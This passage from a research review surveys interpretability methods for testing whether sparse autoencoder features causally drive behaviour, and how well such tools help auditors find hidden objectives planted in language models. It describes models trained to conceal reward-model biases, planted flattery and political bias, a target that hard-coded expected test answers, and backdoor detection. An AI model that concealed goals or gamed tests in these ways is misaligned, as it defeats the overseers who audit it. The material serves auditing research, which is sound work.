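In most audits, a feature can fail a causal test because its label is wrong. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* by studying features that correspond to a single word. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's logit, the score the model gives a word before converting it to a probability. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and dictionary, ablating these features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating random features with similar activity.

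Most of the effects were small. For content nouns, which made up about half of the features, the word's logit dropped by 0.063 on average, which lowers the word's odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. A feature can therefore have an accurate label and a statistically reliable effect, yet contribute little to the output.

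The effect also depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, with one family of dictionaries, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed, which a measurement of the final output can miss.

Whether other features could make up for an ablated one also depended on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues tested this by reading off a prediction at the ablated layer and checking whether each word kept roughly its previous rank. In Gemma 3 1B, this happened for 91% of the features from one family of dictionaries and 68% of those from another. The figure was 96% to 98% for two models based on Llama, but both the model and the dictionary were different there. An auditor who changes dictionaries therefore has to repeat the ablations as well as the ranking.

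*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) had even firmer ground truth because it used a toy model with invented concepts. The model compressed 32 concepts into eight numbers and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained dictionaries on those numbers and matched each of the 22 concepts to the feature with the most similar direction, then presented one concept at a time and checked whether the matching feature fired. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired, so ablating them had no effect. The same was true of two features (9%) in a well-trained dictionary.

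The 77% figure is the share of inert features among all 22 matches. Bal describes it as the share among matches that meet a common standard, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but identifies only one of the 17 inert features as meeting that standard. When Bal retrained the dictionaries with tighter control over numerical randomness, 18 matches in the degraded dictionary met the standard, and three of those (17%) were inert. The well-trained dictionary again had two inert features out of 22. In a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, seven of 83 concepts had a match under a looser standard, and one of the seven matched features never fired.

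The failures in the well-trained dictionary occurred because the toy model had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite ends of one direction, and the dictionary gave each pair a single feature. A feature's activity can't be negative, so it fired for only one of the two concepts, even though its cosine similarity with the other was above 0.999, ignoring sign. Subtracting the feature's direction still produced that other concept, and moved it at least 200 times as much as it moved the rest.

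OpenAI's attribution score ignores whether a feature fired, so a feature could rank highly and steer the model well without having fired on any of the audited texts. Its label, which is based on other texts where it did fire, might then describe something unrelated to the behaviour, or even its opposite. Auditors can catch this by checking whether each top feature fired on the audited texts.

### Which rankings predict effects?

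Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking most directly. They used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with short answers, such as capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. They ablated single features and compared the change in the answer's probability with two predictions. A gradient-based prediction for the same prompt got the direction of the change right in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A prediction based on the statistical relationship between the feature's activity and the output got it right in only 17% to 35%.

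The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because that prediction used only the last token. If a feature fired only earlier in the prompt, the prediction was no change, which counted as a miss. Guo and colleagues left out ablations that had no effect, so inactive features did not inflate either figure.

A second comparison is closer to an audit, whose list of features depends on averages over many prompts. For each task, the researchers used some of the prompts to select up to ten features by each rule, then ablated the whole set on the remaining prompts. For every model and task, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or a linear fit. They also had larger effects than most sets chosen by a simple difference in average activity. Attribution had a larger average effect than a more sophisticated activity-based method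 in three of the four models, but a smaller one in Gemma 2 2B.

Attribution was less reliable at picking the single most important feature. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, the feature it ranked first had the largest steering effect on the shortlist. The same was true of the two activity-based scores in only three combinations and one, respectively. An auditor can therefore expect the top of an attribution list to contain influential features, but shouldn't assume that the first feature matters most.

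| Ranking of features | Model and behaviour | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution difference | OpenAI models, misalignment and undue agreement | Steering | Larger average effects than the activity list |
| Attribution | Four open models, short answers | Ablating sets of features | Larger effects than most activity-based sets |
| SHAP scores for a separate classifier | GPT-2 small, sentiment | Steering | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect |
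| Cohen's d | GPT-2 small, names | Ablating the top feature | Accuracy on "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% |
| Cohen's d | Gemma 3 12B, reasoning | Steering with three features | Accuracy unchanged or lower |

The attribution scores that predicted effects well all used gradients from the audited model's own output. The SHAP scores, which used a separate classifier, predicted effects poorly. Rankings by activity are good at finding features that accompany a behaviour. Some of those features are causes, since a few on OpenAI's activity lists could also steer the models, but an activity score can't distinguish causes from features that merely respond to a word like "keys".

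The evidence for attribution is also stronger for one-word answers than for misalignment. For one-word answers, researchers have compared attribution scores with the ablation effects they are meant to estimate. In the misalignment studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing showed that top-ranked features can change behaviour, but they did not show how closely each feature's score matched its contribution to the original answers.

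## What does a successful or failed intervention prove?

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. Natural use is the narrower claim that the model relied on the feature when it gave the answer under study. For example, adding OpenAI's "provocative" feature to a well-behaved model was sufficient to make it misbehave, but that doesn't show that the misbehaving model relied on the feature.

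Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour. If ablating a feature on the prompt that produced a bad answer makes that answer less likely, this is also good evidence that the model was using the feature naturally, because the ablation removed activity that the prompt itself had caused. Adding a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Auditors also subtract a feature's direction to suppress a behaviour, but this is closer to steering than to ablation, since they usually subtract the same amount whether the feature was strongly active or inactive.

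| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation weakens the behaviour | The output depended on the feature in the cases tested | Whether the ablation simply damaged the model |
| Ablation changes nothing | The rest of the model can produce the behaviour without the feature | Whether the feature matters when its backups are missing |
| Steering produces the behaviour | The feature can produce it at that strength | Whether the model ever uses the feature that way |
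| Steering changes nothing | The feature can't produce it alone at the strengths tested | Whether the behaviour needs it together with other features |

### Why a failed ablation does not clear a feature

Take two features, a and b, that back each other up, as in the earlier Shapley example. Both have an activity of 1, and the loss on the answer they promote is:

loss = −min(a + b, 1)

| Features left in place | Loss | Cost of the removal |
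|---|---|---|
| a and b | −1 | 0 |
| a only | −1 | 0 |
| b only | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Suppose removing either of two features leaves the model's output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. Attribution also gives each feature a score of zero, while Shapley values give each 0.5. Either feature is enough to maintain the output without the other, so removing one at a time can't show which of them the model used.

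If we add a feature c that also has an activity of 1 but no influence on the loss, its activity, gradient and ablation effect are identical to b's. No score built from these three numbers can therefore distinguish b, the backup, from c, which is irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same can happen with a backup that is completely dormant until another component fails. It proposes removing the known components first, then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. In the example, once a is removed, ablating b raises the loss by 1, while ablating c still has no effect.

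On the names task in GPT-2 small, three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) are largely responsible for writing the correct name. The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 logits above the incorrect one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

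Gong and colleagues then checked how often each method ranked a backup head above a head that was not a backup. Their method did so 94% of the time, and the best attribution score from the intact model did so 67% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to 40%, so it was responding to which heads were missing and not just to the amount of damage. But the method needs a starting set to remove, and these tests used attention heads, not features. An auditor could try removing the top 100 features and looking for others whose effects then grow.

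Backups also complicate definitions of what a feature represents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) counts part of a model as representing a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. If the only manipulation were ablating a or b alone, neither would meet this standard, although together they account for the whole effect. The failed "keys" ablation in GPT-2 was inconclusive for the same reason.

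### Later layers that compensate

Ablating a component can also change what later components do. In the names circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguished two ways this happens. Backup heads, which copy names, pay more attention to the correct name once the main heads are gone. Negative heads, which normally suppress the name the model is about to predict, pay less attention to that name and so suppress it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of text. For many heads, part of the lost effect was restored after ablation. This happened even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention heads or neurons to compensate for them.

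Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to damage. They asked four open models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers gradually weakened these core neurons and measured the contributions of 81 downstream directions, mostly in later layers. If a component switched on, its contribution should bend suddenly at some point, but 68 of the 81 followed roughly a straight line. Of these, 52 were what the researchers call counterweights, which oppose the core neurons' signal less as that signal weakens.

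Suppose, for example, that a core feature adds 4 to the model's preference for an answer, and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the core adds. Ablating the core removes both its 4 and the counterweight's −2, so the preference falls by 2. This understates the core's direct effect but correctly measures its net effect. A gradient that runs through the counterweight also gives 2. Counterweights of this kind are therefore less of a problem for attribution than backups like b, whose contribution the gradient misses entirely.

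Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line and all seven were counterweights. But they claim this linear relationship only within the natural range of activity, since the response levelled off beyond it. They also chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere.

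### Zero against mean ablation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed activity. In one small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a researcher looked for the attention head that drove a feature for repeated words. The table shows how the feature's activity changed when the researcher replaced a head's output with zero or with its average:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
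|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation picks out head 3 as the driver of the feature. Under mean ablation, head 2 produces the largest change, but in the opposite direction, so no head appears to drive the feature.

Heads do not normally output exactly zero, so zero ablation puts the rest of the model in a state that did not occur in training. For this reason, the researcher trusted the mean-ablation result. But the averages came from the same repeated-word prompts, so if head 3 had signalled a repetition on all of them, its average would have kept some of that signal. The disagreement between the two ablations leaves the claim about head 3 unproven but does not show that it is false. Averages from prompts without repetition would be a better test. Zero is a more natural value for most dictionary features than for heads,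 because most features are inactive on most tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues put such choices on a common scale. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of a statement. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activities on the two prompts, Δ is its activity on the other prompt minus its activity on this one, and v is the replacement value, the dose is:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

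At λ = 1 the neuron has its original value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at −1 it has the other prompt's value. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint m is 2.5. Setting the neuron to zero is meant to remove the signal, but it more than reverses the signal on the true statement (a dose of λ = −1.67) and strengthens it on the false one (λ = +1.67).

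Mean ablation removes the signal only if the average is 2.5. If three-quarters of the texts used to compute the average are true statements, the average is 3.25. The dose is then 0.5 on true statements, which leaves half of the signal, and −0.5 on false ones, which partly reverses it.

### Why a successful steer can mislead

Researchers often steer a feature to strengths it never reaches naturally. Suppose the loss is −max(f − 4, 0) and the feature's activity f never exceeds 2 on real text. Raising f to 10 lowers the loss by 6, but the feature has no effect on the loss on real text because f never rises above 4 there.

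The output can also reflect the feature's label without the model using the concept sensibly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a feature that fires on the word "primary". Moderate strengths had no visible effect, but at a high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if every word came after "primary".

Steering one concept usually moves others as well. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They selected features by attribution, set each to five times its maximum activity, and divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on unrelated ones. In Gemma 2 2B this ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.32, so the side effects together were typically three or four times as large as the intended effect, though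 any single side effect was usually smaller than the intended one. The features had looked well separated when the researchers examined only what activated them.

General damage can even look like an improvement. If a model misbehaves on 30% of prompts and an intervention turns half of its answers into gibberish, the rate of misbehaviour may fall to 15% even if the feature is unrelated to it. Intervening on random features of similar strength can also lower the rate. If that brings it down to 20%, only the remaining five percentage points of the drop are specific to the chosen feature. For this comparison to work, the random intervention has to disturb the model as much as the original one does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) matches the disturbance in this way for a vision model, using random controls that keep the size and position of each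 ablation but not its relation to what the removed part had computed.

An intervention can have a larger effect than ablating random features and still not do what was intended. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied features that distinguish people and things a 27-billion-parameter model knows from those it doesn't, with the aim of making the model better at judging when to answer. Ablating 200 features had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of random sets. However, on questions about things the model knew, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero, as judged by another model. The ablation had a specific effect, but it made the model invent more.

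A failed steering attempt is no more conclusive than a successful one. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7% of features at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model did not respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic feature steering in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

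### One feature, many effects

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives two examples in which averaging over prompts hid that an effect was absent or reversed on some of them. One feature seemed important for the names task as a whole but mattered for only one of the two orders in which the names can appear. Steering towards support for gun rights worked smoothly on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of prompts.

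In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a feature affects a model's output differently in different contexts. They applied their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, to thousands of features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using three kinds of dictionary with about 65,000 features each. For each feature, they collected up to 64 contexts where it was active. In each context they ran the rest of the model twice, once from the dictionary's full reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction without the feature. The difference in the logits is the feature's effect in that context. Removing a feature always changes the activations along the same line, so if the effects point in different directions, the later layers must have treated the change differently.

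To compare the effects, they scaled each one to length 1, giving a direction vᵢ for context i, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of contexts:

C = average of vᵢ·vⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j

C is 1 if every removal changes the output in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated. If two of four removals change the output in one direction and the other two change it in exactly the opposite direction, C is −1/3. If those four effects are also equal in size, they average to zero, even though every removal changed the output. When a feature's effects had no single direction, the researchers checked for looser patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions.

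They expected the answer to depend on the feature's role. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. Copying "apple" and copying "car" are the same operation, but each has to raise the probability of a different word.

| Features | Number analysed | One consistent direction | Effects confined to a few dimensions |
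|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU dictionary | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| Value-like, TopK dictionary | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka dictionary | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |
| Pointer-like, all dictionaries | 239 | 3 | 1.3% |

Almost no features of either kind had one consistent direction. Value-like features more often had effects with some structure, while most pointer-like features fitted none of the patterns or had effects scattered over many dimensions.

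Nine pointer-like features from the TopK dictionary were still necessary, as a group, for most of the model's correct answers in a task where it had to give the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Hoang and colleagues considered only examples the model normally got right. Removing the nine features together reduced accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This doesn't show that each of the nine was necessary.

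These figures may make features look less consistent than an auditor would find them. The method compares changes across the model's whole vocabulary, so a feature that reliably made answers ruder could count as scattered if the rude words differed between contexts. An auditor interested in rudeness could repeat the comparison with a rudeness score instead of the full set of logits. The researchers also selected the two kinds of feature by different procedures, which could explain part of the difference between them.

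### The dispute over feature steering

On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting a model to mention a concept easily beat steering it with dictionary features. In each test, the model has to follow an instruction while steering pushes it towards an unrelated concept. A judge gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

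Arad and colleagues blamed the choice of features. Some features, which they call input features, mainly detect patterns in the text, while output features mainly promote particular words, and few do both strongly. Their output score identifies the second kind by amplifying a feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how probable the words associated with the feature's direction become. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.1 gave these results on Gemma 2 9B:

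| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered features with AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own rerun of that baseline, the gain was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Their results also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, whereas the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts.

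*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for the dropped concepts by comparing scores at each level of coverage. Selecting features by written descriptions of both what activates them and what they do to the output did 30.5% better than selecting them by output score and 23.2% better than using no filter. The output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter. That test used a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the filter's benefit varies.

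A readable dictionary is not necessarily good for steering either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries on three models and found a rank correlation of 0.298 between how well labels predicted the features' activity and how well the features steered. In a pair of these dictionaries, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. Choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next word raised the steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, while choosing them by output score gave 0.233. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activity best matches a behaviour are not the best ones for steering towards it.

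In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites' subjects, steering came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench, though it remained below prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection procedure made little difference, so features chosen by activity alone can steer well when their labels are good. Some of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels.

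All these results concern sufficiency. Selecting features by their effect on the output works partly because the selection is itself a small steering test, and it doesn't show whether the model uses those features without steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "*controlled* damage" that makes a model less useful in production, but they value it in research for checking whether a feature's label is right.

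## Do these tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

In most experiments so far, the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, for instance, started from answers that a grader had marked as misaligned. An auditor of a new model may have no such answers and has to discover what is wrong before explaining it.

Researchers test this by planting a behaviour in a model without telling the auditor what it is, then counting how often the auditor finds it with and without a given tool. Because they planted the behaviour, they know the right answer and can score the auditor against it, which they can't do with an ordinary model.

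### The blind auditing game

Anthropic ran a well-known auditing game with four teams of people, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its training included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, like an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the odd behaviours had a single motive, pleasing the reward model.

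*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective. But the teams could question the model and analyse its training data as well as search a dictionary of features, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on the training data. The result therefore doesn't show that a team with only a ranked list of features would have found the objective.

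A later experiment with AI agents as auditors shows more clearly what the features contributed. The agents could succeed with a feature dictionary trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that feature search may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor who looks up the passages that activate a "reward model bias" feature will be reading the documents that planted the bias. Misbehaviour in an ordinary model may not come from such documents.

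### AuditBench

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models for AI agents to audit repeatedly. The 14 behaviours they planted in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation.

The researchers trained each behaviour into models in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them on answers with the confessions edited out. For half of the models, they also used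 a method called KTO to penalise the original confessions, which made those models less likely to confess.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target in each setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

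| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the answer's opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

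The three best tools do not use the target model's internals. One of them, text completion, removes the chat format and has the target continue raw text, which can lead it to reproduce something like its training data. Another uses a helper model to write a varied batch of prompts, run them all, and return the results to the agent.

Text completion had the highest overall success rate because it did so well on the models trained on documents, succeeding in 86.6% of runs without the KTO penalty and 82.6% with it. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

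Tools that use the model's internals did worse. On models trained on documents without KTO, five such tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations without KTO, and they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on both groups trained with KTO. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

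The autoencoder tool's design limits what we can conclude from this result. The tool ran the target on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The tool ranked features by activity alone, without subtracting each feature's activity on ordinary text or estimating its effect on the output. Generic prompts may also fail to activate the features behind a behaviour that appears only in specific contexts, such as discussions of foreign policy.

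AuditBench therefore didn't test attribution. Replacing the activity ranking with an attribution difference would also be hard, because calculating the difference requires answers that show the behaviour, and the agent doesn't yet know what the behaviour is. An agent could use attribution later to investigate a strange answer it found while chatting, but none of the tools in the benchmark offered this.

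The feature tool clearly helped in one case, a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the model detected this scepticism in one of 16 runs, and adding the feature tool raised this to eight. The tool showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the helper-model tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same target. The researchers had also used this target, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so it isn't a fully independent test. Despite this gain, the feature tool barely changed the agent's average success rate across all targets, so it must have made little difference or done harm on most of the others.

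### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The agent often neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it. When it could choose the opening words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model did much of this work for the agent, which explains why the same technique could add over 20 points with a helper and nothing without one.

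Other tools distracted the agent. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment it didn't have, and the agent then followed up on the false confession. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. With Petri, the agent detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected an animal-welfare bias in only 37, down from 60.

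The agent also struggled to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the tests' expected answers. The feature tool reported "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the truth, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. It made similar mistakes with evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

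These results only cover how Claude Haiku 4.5 used feature lists, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their scoring also favours making many different guesses, because nine wrong answers carry no penalty if the tenth is right. Since every target had a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

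Other studies count false alarms. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could inspect a model's weights and run it. Of 114 models with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted by editing a few neurons, Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56%. Of 103 unedited models, Astra flagged one and Opus two. Astra never declared a model clean, and it gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models.

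### Translating activations into text

A list of features leaves the auditor to work out what they mean together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation vector in ordinary sentences. A copy of the audited model receives one vector and writes a description of it. A second, shortened copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, measured by:

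share of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (mean squared distance of the vectors from their average)

The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a measure that does not directly reward a description for being readable or true. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the description-writing model on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised it when its style drifted too far.

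Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The test used the model from the blind auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Without access to the training data, auditors with the tool found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Auditors without it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's description of the activations identified this as an instance of "known reward model biases". Sparse-autoencoder features didn't help, whether or not the auditor could search the training data. They revealed single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

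The comparison favoured the new tool in some ways. The autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study, whereas the feature dictionary learned only from generic text. This is a fair advantage, because a company could do the same with its own models. The choice of layer is more questionable, because an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which one to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, though they settled the rules before grading all the runs.

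The descriptions can also be false. One description of a poem quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Auditors can easily catch false claims about the text by comparing them with it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. They therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and test it by other means.

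In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they confirmed this by searching the training data.

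In another case, the researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was ignoring the tool. An attribution graph of the model's features supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for 92 at the tool's output. The auditor already had an answer to explain and a hypothesis to test, and attribution is better suited to that than to an open-ended search.

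They also edited some descriptions, rebuilt the vectors, and steered the model with the resulting change in the vectors. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished rhyme changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows that the descriptions contained information the model could use, but not that every sentence in them was accurate.

The autoencoder is also limited by the compute it needs. It generates about 500 tokens for every vector it describes, so an auditor can't apply it to a whole long transcript. The main stage of training the autoencoder for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

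### Comparing a model with its relatives

An auditor can also compare a suspect model with similar ones. If someone has trained a behaviour into an existing model, comparing the versions before and after that training removes much of what they share. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' outputs. It collects the words that the trained version favours more than the original does, and an agent uses them to infer the purpose of the training. It can also separate two subjects when the training covered both.

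Shone and Dunlap compare individual neurons in a model before and after further training. Neurons usually stay in the same places during this training, so an auditor can match them between the two versions. The comparison helped an auditor find planted behaviours in models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from apparently unrelated training data (subliminal learning). Shone and Dunlap also built methods that detect such behaviours from the weights alone.

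The planted behaviours provided one check on Shone and Dunlap's reading of neurons. In their companion study, they tested that reading more directly by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They also examined public models that other people had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This result is more realistic for auditors because nobody had built those models as a test.

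The reference feature atlas of Wu and Che compares a model with a panel of four others. Its dictionary of 65,536 features learns to rebuild the activations of all four at once. To audit a fifth model, the auditor keeps this dictionary and fits only a linear map D from the shared features' activity z to the new model's activations h. The part left over is:

r = h − Dz

A second, smaller dictionary trained on r should then pick out what is unusual about the new model. Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models promoted a fictional dessert brand, defended Ptolemy's astronomy, or argued for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Wu and Che then ranked the leftover features by how much more active they were on texts with the objective than on control texts. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. By comparison, the best relevant feature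 on Mistral ranked 12th in an ordinary dictionary and ninth in one trained on a pair of models.

This was an easier task than AuditBench, because the researchers already knew that the model was promoting a dessert and had texts that showed it. The result shows that removing shared features can improve a ranking by activity, but it doesn't show that the atlas would lead an auditor to a behaviour they didn't already suspect.

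Wu and Che checked the finding by steering against the six highest-ranked directions while the model generated text. The rate of planted content fell from 100% to zero. On control prompts, the rate was zero both before and after steering, which provides little evidence about side effects. They note that such interventions can make answers generic.

The leftover part is also large, containing 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's. Even for models in the panel, the shared features missed 31% to 53%. A feature can therefore appear in the second dictionary because the first one was incomplete, even if it isn't peculiar to the audited model. A fault that all the panel models share will look normal and may not appear in the second dictionary.

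### How realistic are planted behaviours?

The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily auditors find it. In AuditBench, which planted the same 14 behaviours in each group of models, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents without KTO and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with KTO. Because the rate depends so much on the training method, neither figure is a good estimate of how often auditors would find a behaviour that arose by accident.

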